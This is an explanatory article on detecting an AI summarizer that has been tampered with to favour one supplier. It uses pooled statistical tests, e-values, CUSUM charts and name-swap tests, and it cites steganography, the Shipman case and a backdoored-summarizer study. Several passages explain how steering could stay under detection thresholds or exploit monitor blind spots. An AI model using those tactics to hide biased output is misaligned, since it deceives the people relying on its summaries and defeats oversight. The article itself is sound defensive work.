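| 66.5% | 3.5 points | 2,280 | 46 weeks |
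| 68% | 2 points | 6,920 | 2.7 years |
| 69% | 1 point | 27,500 | More than 10 years |

In the closely contested market described earlier, a 2-point tilt misdirected five orders a year, and a 1-point tilt aimed at the closest contests misdirected 25. A pooled test on coverage would take years to catch either tilt, and few offices will keep the same summarizer for that long.

The same formula works for an AI judge's verdicts. In the earlier example, steering a tenth of the summaries about one supplier raised the share that the judge flagged from 19% to about 25%. Detecting that rise takes about 580 summaries, coincidentally the same as the figure for facts. If the summarizer steers 1% of all summaries and the department pools everything, detection takes about 54,000 summaries, roughly a year's worth. The department would also need to know the judge's false-alarm rate to within a small fraction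 of a percentage point.

These figures all assume a single test on a number of facts fixed in advance. A department that tested every week and stopped at the first alarm would be much more likely to get a false alarm, so repeated tests need stricter thresholds.

### Facts from the same document

Facts from the same document tend to be kept or dropped together. A two-sentence summary of a long audit will omit several adverse facts at once, while a full paragraph may keep them all. Five facts from one audit therefore carry less information than one fact from each of five audits.

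Suppose each document contains five adverse facts, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.2. If the facts were independent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the number kept would be 5 times that of a single fact. Correlation adds 0.2 times the single-fact variance for each of the 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, which raises the total to 5 + 20 × 0.2 = 9 times. This is 1.8 times the variance for independent facts, so the department needs 1.8 times as many facts, or about 1,040 instead of 580, which is 21 weeks' worth. For *m* facts per document with correlation *ρ*, the multiplier is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

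Correlation across all documents is worse. If the supplier updates the model in March and the new version writes shorter summaries, coverage falls for every document at once, and collecting more documents won't average out the drop.

### Testing every supplier

The department usually won't know which supplier to suspect. If it tests 500 suppliers at a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest summarizer will produce five false alarms on average. *Bonferroni's correction* divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. Each supplier is then tested at 0.002%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 500 to at most 1%. The threshold moves from 2.33 to 4.11 standard deviations below the honest average. Detecting the 7-point tilt then takes about 1,280 facts (26 weeks) if the facts are independent, or about 2,300 facts (46 weeks) with the correlation above.

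The false-alarm rate for each supplier falls 500-fold, while the department needs only 2.2 times as much evidence. A judge that looks at one summary at a time has no comparable way to become more reliable, because a single summary contains limited evidence.

The main difficulty is that most suppliers generate too few documents. A thousand documents a week across 500 suppliers is an average of two each. If each document contains one adverse fact, the average supplier would take 12 years to accumulate 1,280 of them. The department could pool small suppliers by owner, region or the purchasing manager who handles them, but this helps only if the steering targets the same groups.

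A department that already has a reason to suspect one supplier, such as a tip-off, can test that supplier alone at the ordinary threshold, provided the reason doesn't come from the summaries being tested. Picking the worst-looking of 500 suppliers and then testing it alone on the same summaries amounts to testing all 500 without the correction.

### Hidden messages and the square root law

Researchers in *steganography*, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material, have studied a similar problem for two decades. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), imagined a criminal who hides data on a computer full of ordinary photographs by making tiny changes to their pixels. The police have a detector, but it makes so many mistakes that it would also flag many pictures on an innocent person's computer. *Batch steganography* means spreading the data over a collection,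 and *pooled steganalysis* means combining the detector's scores to decide whether the collection contains any hidden data. According to *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025), investigators still typically score each picture separately and then use a function to combine the scores.

Ker tested several such functions on collections drawn from 14,000 photographs. Detection was poor with 10 pictures when the hidden data took up 1% of a collection's capacity, and with 1,000 pictures when it took up 0.1%. In both cases, reliability rose quickly as the collection grew. Detecting a tenth of the proportion took about a hundred times as many pictures, as the 1/*δ*² rule predicts, although Ker tested only a few collection sizes.

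The same arithmetic also limits the hider. Under the *square root law*, the amount that someone can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who gets four times as much material to hide data in but can hide only twice as much data at the same risk.

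For a summarizer, let *T* = *nδ* be the total number of extra facts that steering removes. Chance moves the count by √(*np*(1 − *p*)), so *T* stays within the noise only if it grows no faster than √*n*. The amount per fact, *T*/*n*, then has to shrink as 1/√*n*. At a 1% false-alarm rate and a known 70% baseline, the test catches the summarizer half the time when *T* is about 1.07√*n*:

| Period | Adverse facts about the supplier | Extra facts hidden, at even odds of an alarm | Per 100 facts |
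|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 650 | 27 | 4.2 |
| 1 year | 2,600 | 54 | 2.1 |
| 4 years | 10,400 | 109 | 1.0 |
| 16 years | 41,600 | 217 | 0.5 |

The compromised summarizer in the running example hides about 180 facts a year, more than three times the limit in the one-year row. To stay at even odds for 16 years, it would have to cut its tilt from 7 points to half a point.

So far this covers only one test, and a cleverer one might do better. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a short proof that no detector can escape the law in a simple case, in which every item is an independent yes or no and hiding data changes the probability of a yes. Facts that a summary keeps or drops fit that description well. The proof uses *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For one fact and a small tilt, it is about *δ*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)).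 Divergences of independent facts add up, so the total is:

*D* = *nδ*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) = *T*² / (2*np*(1 − *p*))

If *T* grows with √*n*, *D* stays constant. A small *D* limits every detector, because the false-alarm rate and miss rate must add up to at least 1 − √(*D*/2), and guessing gives a sum of 1. If the summarizer hid nine extra facts in a year, *D* would be about 0.074, and the two error rates of any test based on which facts survived would add up to at least 81%. If it hid between nine and 54, the department would have some chance of catching it, but not a good one.

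The law also holds for covert radio, where a sender tries to transmit without a listener noticing. In *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time* (2014), Bash, Goeckel and Towsley build on their earlier proof of this by considering a listener who doesn't know which of many time slots the sender will use. The listener has to watch every slot and compare the strongest signal with a higher threshold, because one of many silent slots will often look busy by chance. The sender can therefore transmit more, by a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of slots. Testing many suppliers requires a higher threshold for the same reason. With 500 suppliers, it raises the one-year figure in the table from 54 facts to 96.

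The law limits how many facts a summarizer can hide, but it does not directly limit the damage. The summarizer that won 25 orders hid only 25 facts to do so, less than half the one-year figure.

### When the honest rate is uncertain

The proofs above assume that the investigator knows exactly how the untampered source behaves. Of their assumptions, this one fails worst for summaries, because the honest rate depends on document type, length, topic and model version.

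Suppose an honest summarizer would keep 68% of this supplier's adverse facts because the supplier's audits are unusually long, but the department believes the figure is 70%. After 580 facts, the false-alarm rate is about 10% instead of 1%. After 2,840 facts, a little over a year's worth, it is 50%, and it keeps rising as more facts are added.

Ker met the same problem in 2006. In the photographs from the main experiment, the detector's average error on clean pictures was only 0.00018, on a scale where 1 means a picture full of hidden data. For some other kinds of picture, the average error was 0.005 or more, enough to cause a great many false alarms in the pooled tests. Ker points out that a constant error of that size looks exactly like a small amount of data hidden in every picture.

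Ker suggests two responses, and both have limits. An investigator can decide on the largest innocent error that seems possible and allow for it. If the purchasing department allowed three points, it would raise an alarm only when coverage was significantly below 67%. Catching a fall to 63% would then take about 1,830 facts instead of 580, and the department could not catch a steady tilt of three points or less. Alternatively, the investigator can stop relying on the average and look for a cluster of items that differ from the rest. This can catch strong steering in a few summaries but not a slight tilt in all of them.

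Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, show how much the hider gains from this uncertainty. The hidden message can grow only with √*n* when everyone knows exactly how noisy a channel is, but in proportion to *n* when they know only a range for the noise level. If honest coverage for the supplier could be anywhere from 66% to 74%, a summarizer that should keep 70% can keep 67% indefinitely. That hides 78 facts a year, or 312 over four years, compared with 109 in the table.

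Suppose the department estimates the 70% baseline from 1,000 comparable facts that an untampered summarizer handled. The sampling error in that estimate is about 1.4 points, so at a 1% false-alarm rate the department has only an even chance of catching a 3.4-point tilt, however many suspect summaries it collects. If it adds comparison facts as fast as suspect ones, this error shrinks and the square root law applies again, although the test for the 7-point tilt needs about twice as many suspect facts as it would with a known baseline. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) reports a parallel to the law for detectors with imperfect knowledge of the source. A larger comparison sample reduces only sampling error, however, and doesn't correct the bias that arises if its documents differ systematically from the favoured supplier's.

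### Steering that the test doesn't measure

Che and colleagues recommend taking the square root law "with a pinch of salt", because in some models hidden capacity grows in proportion to the material even when the investigator knows the source perfectly. This can happen if the hider also knows the source perfectly, and so can produce altered items with exactly the same statistics as clean ones. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, think nobody is likely to manage this for complex material such as digital media. (They also extend the law to items that depend on their neighbours, so independence is a less critical assumption than it first appears.)

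A summarizer can avoid detection much more easily if the department tests only coverage. It could hide one adverse fact in each of the 25 closest contests and report one extra adverse fact in each of 25 contests that the supplier was certain to win or lose. The supplier would still win the close orders, but coverage would stay at exactly 70%, so the department could not detect the steering from the total, however many summaries it checked.

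But steering can't match honest summaries in every respect, because it has to change something that matters to the reader. A hidden message doesn't have this constraint, because only the recipient, who has a secret key, needs to notice any change. Here, the steered summaries have lower coverage in close contests than in the others, and a department that tested the two groups separately could find the difference. However, the department has to think of the right comparison and correct for each one it tries.

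A hider who knows the detector can also exploit its blind spots. In *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024), the hider used a detector to choose where to put the data. The safe amount grew roughly as *n*^0.85 instead of *n*^0.5 for at least tens of thousands of uses, so four times the material could safely hold about 3.2 times the data instead of twice as much. This is apparently because the detector barely reacts to hidden data in a sizeable minority of pictures.

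In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) then gave the two sides different detectors. When the hider spread the data cautiously, the exponent was between 0.77 and 0.85 if both sides had the same detector. It fell to between 0.50 and 0.66 if the hider planned with an older detector and the investigator used a neural network. The difference was sometimes small, particularly when both sides used neural networks. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise investigators to keep their detector secret and make it different from any the hider is likely to have. For a purchasing department, that means keeping at least part of its list of important facts away from anyone who can change the summarizer.

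The hider also benefits from having more places to choose from. *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2023) examines a pattern in which pooled detection at first gets worse as the collection of pictures grows, even though the amount hidden per picture stays the same. A summarizer with more documents could similarly wait for the ones where an omission looks natural.

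### Rare but strong steering

Averages reveal a slight, even tilt well but are poor at revealing steering confined to a small group. Suppose the thousand weekly documents contain 1,000 adverse facts, 50 of them about the favoured supplier. A 7-point fall for that supplier lowers the company-wide average by only 0.35 points. Because this change is 20 times smaller, detecting it takes nearly 400 times as many facts. The company-wide test gets 20 times as many facts each week, so the wait grows roughly 20-fold, from 12 weeks for that supplier alone to more than four years. Testing each supplier separately cuts the wait to 26 weeks, even with the correction for 500 suppliers.

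*Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) describes the equivalent approach for finding one user among many who is hiding data in pictures on a network. Testing every picture separately can produce so many false alarms that the guilty user is hard to pick out. Most methods instead treat each user's pictures as a group and look for the user whose group differs most from the others. The innocent users serve as the baseline, which avoids training a detector on pictures that may not resemble theirs. Comparing suppliers this way is fair only among firms with similar documents.

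Grouping by supplier works less well if the supplier that benefits from the steering is not the one that triggers it. If a summarizer helps Harrow by reporting more of its rivals' faults, Harrow's own coverage stays at 70% and each rival's rises only slightly. The department would have to pool all of Harrow's rivals and test for coverage that is too high as well as too low.

The steering may be concentrated in a few of the favoured supplier's documents. Suppose ten documents a week contain five adverse facts each, and the summarizer treats nine documents honestly but drops all five facts from the tenth. The average falls by the same 7 points. If facts disappear independently, an honest summary loses all five only once in about 400 documents (0.3⁵), so two such summaries in a fortnight would be strong evidence of steering. Under a standard model with the correlation of 0.2 from earlier, the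 honest rate is about one in 36. Counting the summaries that omit all five facts would then give a reliable alarm in about six weeks, compared with 21 weeks using the average.

That count is almost useless against a thinly spread tilt, which rarely removes everything from a document. Ker found the same trade-off for pictures, where the best way to hide data depended on how the investigator combined the scores. If the investigator counted how many scores were above zero, it was best to fill a few pictures completely. If the investigator averaged the scores, spreading the data made no difference. Against a more sophisticated test based on likelihoods, spreading was best for very small amounts of data and concentrating was best for larger ones.

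A purchasing department can run both tests, each at a 0.5% false-alarm rate, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1%. If the facts are independent, the test of the average then needs about 660 facts instead of 580 to catch the 7-point tilt.

Another option is to train a program to combine the scores. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, tested one against six ways of spreading the same amount of hidden data over a collection of pictures. Its average error rate was about 2 percentage points lower than from taking the mean or maximum score, and within 1 point of the rate for a detector that was given the hider's strategy. That detector caught concentrated hiding almost perfectly with about 10 pictures. The trained program needed about 100 to do as well against the hardest strategy to detect, which adapted the amount of data to each picture. However, Zakaria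 and colleagues had trained the program on all six strategies it later faced, and an office has no such examples of how its own summarizer might steer.

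## Watching for a change over time

A purchasing department that receives weekly summaries won't want to wait until week 12 for a pooled test if the evidence is already strong in week 6. But retesting the accumulated summaries each week creates another chance of wrongly flagging an honest summarizer. If each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% within a year and approaches 100% as testing continues.

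Repeatedly testing data as it accumulates raises the chance of a false alarm. Klim McPherson explained this to doctors in a two-page note, which Gluud and Thorlund (2025) describe in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson showed that testing a trial's accumulating data ten times raises a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that using a threshold of 1.07% for each test brings the overall rate back to 5%. This correction works only if the number of tests is fixed beforehand, which a department can't do if it monitors a summarizer for as long as it is in use.

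### Betting against an honest summarizer

An *e-value* measures evidence as the winnings from a bet, and an investigator may check it at any time. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a sceptic who bets against a hypothesis at the odds it implies. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

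In the running example, the hypothesis is that the summarizer is honest and keeps 70% of adverse facts about the favoured supplier. The sceptic suspects it is steered and keeps 63%. She starts with $1 and bets all her money on each fact in turn. A dropped fact multiplies her money by 0.37/0.30 = 1.233, and a kept fact multiplies it by 0.63/0.70 = 0.9. Each multiplier is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the outcome under steering divided by its probability under honesty. The bet is fair because the average multiplier for an honest summarizer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.233 = 1. The average for the steered summarizer is 1.023.

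If *eₙ* is the multiplier for the *n*th fact, the update rule is:

*Eₙ* = *Eₙ₋₁* × *eₙ*, starting from *E₀* = 1

The money roughly doubles in a week when the summarizer keeps 31 of the 50 facts. In a typical week, an honest summarizer keeps 35, and the money shrinks to 58 cents on the dollar.

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often an honest summarizer can make the sceptic rich:

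P(*Eₙ* ≥ 1/*α* for some *n*) ≤ *α*

If the summarizer is honest, the chance that the running e-value ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*, however long the department watches. With *α* = 1%, the alarm threshold is 100. The bound holds for the same reason that it's hard to get rich in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops at $100 can't end up with more than $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $100 is at most 1%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses the same threshold to monitor predictive models after release.

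Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to see how fast evidence accumulates. Each kept fact lowers the log score by 0.105, and each dropped fact raises it by 0.210. Under steering, the average change per fact is 0.37 × 0.2097 − 0.63 × 0.1054, a rise of about 0.011. Evidence of 100 to 1 is a log score of 4.6, which takes about 410 facts on average to reach, or just over eight weeks. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the same general formula, where the expected wait is log(1/*α*) divided by the growth rate.

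The time to an alarm varies widely around the average. The chance of an alarm is about 50% by week 7, 80% by week 12 and 90% by week 15, whereas the fixed-sample test reached 90% at 12 weeks. The department accepts somewhat less power at any given date so that it can check the results whenever it likes.

The 410 figure is also correct only if facts are independent. If a document's facts tend to survive or disappear together, the fact-by-fact bet is no longer fair, because the first few facts help predict the rest. The department should then bet once per document, on how many of its facts the summary keeps. With five facts per document and the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the average wait is about 740 facts, or 15 weeks.

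The sceptic also has to choose what size of tilt to bet on. The bet above does well against a 7-point tilt but is almost useless against a 3.5-point tilt, where its log score barely rises. The standard remedy, described by Ramdas and colleagues, is to split the initial stake among several bets. If the sceptic puts 50 cents on 63% coverage and 50 cents on 66.5%, catching the 7-point tilt takes at most about 60 more facts on average than with the original bet. Catching the 3.5-point tilt takes about 1,860 facts, or 37 weeks. An alarm doesn't establish the exact size of the tilt, since a bet on the wrong size can still win.

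### The cumulative-sum chart

The e-value is very slow to detect tampering if the summarizer starts out honest. Over an honest year, the sceptic loses nearly everything and the log score falls by about 28. If someone then tampers with the summarizer, the score has to regain those 28 points before it can reach 4.6, which takes more than another year.

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or *CUSUM*, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

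*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ₋₁* + *sₙ*), starting from *S₀* = 0

Here *sₙ* is +0.210 for a dropped fact and −0.105 for a kept one. The chart's value is still near zero after a long period of honest summaries, so the chart can quickly detect a change in the summarizer.

The reset weakens the protection against false alarms. Because the chart keeps getting fresh starts, even an honest summarizer will set it off eventually. Statisticians therefore measure false alarms by the *average run length*, the average time until an alarm when nothing has changed. These are approximate figures for the running example, with a known 70% baseline and the same threshold of 4.6 for both methods:

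| Situation | E-value | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Steering from the first day | Alarm after 410 facts (8 weeks) | Alarm after 340 facts (7 weeks) |
| Steering after one honest year | Alarm after 2,920 more facts (58 weeks) | Alarm after 300 more facts (6 weeks) |
| No steering | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm | A false alarm every 10,000 facts (4 years) |

A threshold of 4.6 gives one false alarm in four years for a single supplier, which is tolerable. Across all 500 suppliers, with a total of 1,000 adverse facts a week, it gives about five a year. Raising the threshold to 8.5 cuts that to about one a decade, but roughly doubles the time needed to detect the favoured supplier, to 14 weeks.

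Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, note that when the rates before and after a change are both known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. They extend the approach to cases where the investigator knows only a range for each rate. In their example, the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team started with an average scoring margin of −1 or worse, and the method looked for an improvement to better than +1. With a threshold that allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, it detected a change during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. A purchasing department's chart could allow for a three-point error in the baseline in the same way.

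### The Shipman death certificates

The best-known case for this kind of monitoring is that of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered 215 confirmed victims and probably another 45, though nobody caught him this way. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) recounts how Richard Baker later compared the number of death certificates Shipman signed with the number expected from other local doctors. By 1998, the excess among patients aged 65 and over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of confirmed victims in that age group. Baker calculated this excess from totals alone, without examining individual deaths.

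Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, examined when such a comparison could have raised an alarm. They applied a sequential test, which accumulates likelihood ratios as the e-value does, to Shipman's records from 1979 to 1997. The test would have signalled in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the doctors used for comparison. A rough baseline could similarly delay the detection of a compromised summarizer.

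The earlier date was also only theoretical, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors. Usable data began in 1993. A chart based on those data would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to evidence submitted to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital.

Charting one doctor produces far fewer false alarms than charting all of them. At the end of 1979, Shipman had signed 40 certificates against about 25 expected, enough for an ordinary test at a 5% threshold to flag him. But the same test would have flagged about 1,250 innocent doctors out of 25,000. Researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 GPs for 1993 to 1999, with thresholds raised to allow for testing many doctors, and 12 charts still signalled, including Shipman's. At that rate, the roughly 27,000 GPs in England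 and Wales would produce about 320 alarms.

Most of those alarms would reflect *case mix*, the differences between doctors' patients, rather than wrongdoing. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between GPs even after adjustment for patients' ages. The other 11 doctors who triggered alarms had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. A later pilot scheme identified a doctor with an even higher death rate than Shipman's. He worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and enabled his patients to die at home instead of in hospital.

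Case mix carries over directly to a summarizer, and so does the usual correction for it. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a version of CUSUM in which each patient has their own expected risk. For a fact with honest omission probability *p*, and steering that multiplies the odds of omission by *R*, the score is:

*s* = log(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) if the summary drops the fact

*s* = log(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)) if the summary keeps it

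With *p* = 0.30 and *R* = 1.37, this gives the +0.210 and −0.105 used above. In the earlier case-mix example, an honest summarizer dropped 28% of adverse facts from short delivery notes and 40% from long audits. A dropped fact therefore scores 0.216 for a delivery note and 0.177 for an audit. Without this adjustment, the chart could rise merely because a supplier had started to receive more audits.

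Other features of the Shipman case made detection easier than it would be for a summarizer. His chart was designed to detect a doubled death rate, whereas the 7-point tilt raises the omission rate by less than a quarter, so each expected death provides about ten times as much evidence as each expected omission. Deaths are also unambiguous and must be registered, while a missing fact counts only if a checker thought it mattered. Shipman also had no chart to evade, but someone who compromises a summarizer may know how the department monitors it.

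Spiegelhalter and Best recommend treating an alarm as a screening result that starts a cautious investigation. That investigation would be far easier for supplier reports than for deaths, because the department can reread the original documents and summarize them again with a different model.

### A test on rerouted requests

This kind of monitoring can work quickly when the signal is strong, as a recent experiment on language models shows. *SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) simulated a company that advertises one model, Qwen3-8B, but secretly sends some requests to a cheaper one, Qwen3-1.7B. The auditor asked for eight random digits or a number from 1 to 100, because the two models produce noticeably different patterns when asked for random output.

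SLICE computes an e-value by dividing the real reply's score by the average score of that reply and a set of fresh comparison replies, generated under the hypothesis being tested. It doesn't need a formula for how probable each reply is. Suppose the real reply scores 8 and ten comparison replies from the advertised model score 40 in total. The average over all 11 is 48/11 = 4.36, so the e-value is 8/4.36 = 1.83. If the service is honest, the real reply is one more draw from the same source as the comparison replies, and the average e-value is 1 whatever scoring rule the auditor uses. A poor rule therefore slows detection but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

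The tests used 200 streams of 300 replies, built from real replies, for each prompt and rerouting rate. With a permitted error rate of 10%, SLICE ruled out honest service after a median of 16 or 17 replies when the company rerouted 10% of requests, and after 5 when it rerouted 30%. An existing betting method, which reduced each reply to a yes or no, needed 73 to 81 replies at the 10% rerouting rate. When a conventional interval designed to be checked only once was checked after every reply, it excluded the true rerouting rate at some point in up to 70% of runs, compared with at most 9% for SLICE.

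The tilt in the running example would take much longer to find. Detecting it with the e-value would take about 205 facts at the same 10% error rate, partly because a purchasing department has to use whatever documents its suppliers generate, while the auditor chose prompts that made the two models easy to tell apart.

If the department had a trusted summarizer, the design could still solve one of its worst problems. The department could generate ten honest summaries of each document, then score those and the summary being tested by how many adverse facts they omit. It would not need to know that the honest rate is 70%, and it would compare the summary of a long audit only with other summaries of the same audit. The guarantee would depend on the trusted summarizer behaving exactly as the untampered one would. Cortinovis and colleagues' test assumes every reply comes from one of two known models,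 and they warn that it would have little power to detect a third.

### Steering that never changes

All the CUSUM figures above rely on an outside baseline of 70%. If the department instead took its baseline from the summarizer's first few months, and somebody had already compromised it, the baseline would be 63%. A chart set to detect a further 7-point fall would then stay near zero indefinitely, which the department might find reassuring. A baseline continually updated from recent output has a similar weakness, because a tilt that grows slowly enough will also lower the baseline.

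A chart of this kind can detect a change, but detecting a constant tilt requires an outside baseline. The e-value is well suited to this because it doesn't need data from before and after a change. Small errors in the baseline also affect it less than they affect the fixed-sample test. If honest coverage is 68% instead of 70%, the e-value's false-alarm rate is about 14% no matter how long the department watches, whereas the fixed-sample test's rate keeps rising. The e-value's rate holds steady because 68% is still closer to the honest hypothesis than to the steered one. If honest coverage is below about 66.6%, however, the log score rises on average, and a false alarm will eventually occur.

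### Changes that nobody intended

An uncompromised summarizer can easily cross that line. A model update might cut coverage to 65% for every firm in the files, and a new type of document could do the same for one firm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a paper on monitoring credit-risk models, notes that a change in the mix of cases can shift performance measures even in that field, where outcomes are easier to record than a summarizer's omissions.

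Allowing for small differences helps a little. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a model's behaviour with an earlier version's and lets the auditor choose how large a difference to ignore. But any tolerance wide enough to cover a 5-point fall after an update would also hide most of a 7-point tilt. Comparing the favoured supplier with similar suppliers is usually better, because a fall that affects them all equally cancels out.

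The department could also restart its charts whenever the supplier announces an update to the summarizer. That avoids the false alarm, but an attacker could introduce the tilt with the update, and the new baseline would include it. Running last year's documents through both versions before switching is safer. The favoured supplier's files contain about 2,600 adverse facts, enough to reveal a new 7-point tilt at once instead of after two months. Both versions also summarize the same documents, so a change in the mix of documents can't explain a difference between them.

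## Changing names and sides in the source to expose favouritism

Suppliers send different documents, so if summaries favour one supplier over another, the cause may be the documents rather than the summarizer. A *paired-input test* largely rules out the documents. The tester copies a document, changes one thing, such as the supplier's name, and compares several summaries of each version. Both versions have the same type, length, topic and reported facts, so none of these can explain a difference between the summaries.

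### One note under two names

Suppose a tester takes the longer Harrow note, replaces "Harrow" with an invented name, Calder, and gets ten summaries of each version. These invented results show how many summaries mention each adverse fact:

| Adverse fact | Named Harrow | Named Calder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 valves rejected for cracks | 10 | 10 |
| Contract allows 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Late delivery stopped the line | 6 | 7 |
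| Refund still owed | 2 | 3 |
| **Adverse coverage** | **52.5%** | **70%** |

The contract limit accounts for most of the gap. But a language model rarely writes the same summary twice, so chance alone could have produced this result. Eleven of the 20 summaries mention the limit. If the 20 were split at random into two groups of ten, at least eight of those 11 would fall in the Calder group about 3.5% of the time. The tester also chose this fact because its gap was the largest of four, so the evidence is weaker than the 3.5% figure suggests.

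A convincing test needs more documents. Detecting the 7-point tilt in the running example, with the same 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power as before, takes about 1,180 adverse facts under each name. That is twice as many as the pooled test needs with a known baseline, but the tester can collect them faster because they don't have to come from the favoured supplier's own files. The tester can put that supplier's name into any document where it would be plausible, and the company's archive grows by about 1,000 adverse facts a week, so the test needs little more than one week's documents. Detecting a 1-point tilt takes about 55,000 facts under each name, which is roughly a year's documents, while the pooled test would have taken more than ten years.

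Correlated facts would raise these figures, as they do for a pooled test. Using the same facts in both versions lowers the figures, because a fact that appears in every summary adds no noise to the comparison.

The test needs no outside baseline, so it can expose a bias that has been there from the start. In a document that compares two bidders, the tester can swap their names so that each firm gets the other's record. However, the test can't detect a bias that affects both versions equally, such as leniency towards every supplier. It also misses a bias triggered by a part number or a sales representative's name that the tester forgot to change.

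### What else a name changes

A real firm, unlike an invented one, may appear in a model's training data. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) has a model rate the same passage about a firm's results from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with and without the firm's name. It defines the bias as the score with the name minus the score without it. A positive difference could come from tampering, or from years of favourable news about the firm in the training data.

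Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, found such differences in summarizers that nobody is known to have tampered with. They took about 158,000 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 86,000 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, and replaced each man's name with those of other presidents. The three models that wrote their own sentences, instead of copying sentences from the article, were less likely to name Trump than another president in the same story. Summaries differed most when the article was mainly about the person. The models also tended to associate Biden with the title "Vice President", even in articles from 2021, the year he became president. This looks like outdated knowledge rather than deliberate steering.

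Zhou and Tan leave open what an ideal summarizer should do with two articles that differ only in a name. In purchasing, the answer is usually clearer. A summary of an audit should report what the audit found, so any slant that comes from the supplier's reputation is a fault, even if nobody planted it. But sometimes the supplier's identity is relevant. For example, a day's delay matters more from the only firm that makes a part than from one of twenty.

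Extra comparisons can help separate these explanations. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-department triage by language models, tests changing the gender but not the name, and changing the name within the same gender and racial group. It also repeats identical inputs to measure how much the output varies when nothing has changed. A purchasing department could replace Calder with a second invented name to see how much any change of name affects the summaries. It could then try several real suppliers. If every well-known firm gets gentler treatment than the invented ones, familiarity is the likely cause. Special treatment for Harrow alone would be more suspicious, though Harrow might have a better reputation than the rest.

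### Care records with the gender changed

The closest study to an office testing its own summarizer used the records of a London local authority. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite social workers' descriptions of older people's needs with each person's gender reversed. Rickman excluded records that would not make sense when reversed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length, leaving 617 pairs. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

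Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women, but those from Google's Gemma did. Gemma's summaries contained 15,065 physical-health terms for men and 14,391 for women, although the sources contained the same number for each. One man's summary listed hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the female version included only a fall and "subsequent health complications". Gemma also described a man as having a "complex medical history" but left out "complex" in the female version.

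The women's total was 4.5% lower than the men's. In the running example, the favoured supplier's coverage is 10% lower in relative terms (63% against 70%), so the test picked up a smaller difference than the one the purchasing department is looking for. But it counted words instead of facts and used 7,404 Gemma summaries. The statistical test on the word counts also treated each word as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. A separate analysis of tone, which grouped the summaries by document, also found a gender difference in Gemma's output.

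Rickman then checked whether Gemma was leaving out women's conditions or inventing men's. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary named a condition that was not in the source, so most of the difference came from omission.

One of Rickman's three tools for scoring tone gave different scores to source records that differed only in gender, so Rickman dropped it. A purchasing department should test its AI judge the same way, by having it score the paired sources before any summaries.

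Rickman's models date from 2024 or earlier, but later models also vary in how much bias they show. *HALF* (2025) ran a summarization test with swapped genders and reported scores for inclusion bias, where 0 is best. The scores ranged from 0.007 for a small Llama model to 0.088 for OpenAI's o4-mini. So a paired-input test can find favouritism even in an ordinary model.

### A summarizer that tilted on one name

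*Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) was the first demonstration of deliberate, name-triggered steering. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered a small summarizer to write positive summaries of BBC news articles only when a chosen word appeared in the article, which was "Bolshevik" in the main experiment. When the word was present, a sentiment classifier rated 65.3% of the altered model's summaries as positive, compared with 41.2% of the original model's. Without the word, the altered model's figure was 40.3%, so ordinary use would have revealed almost nothing.

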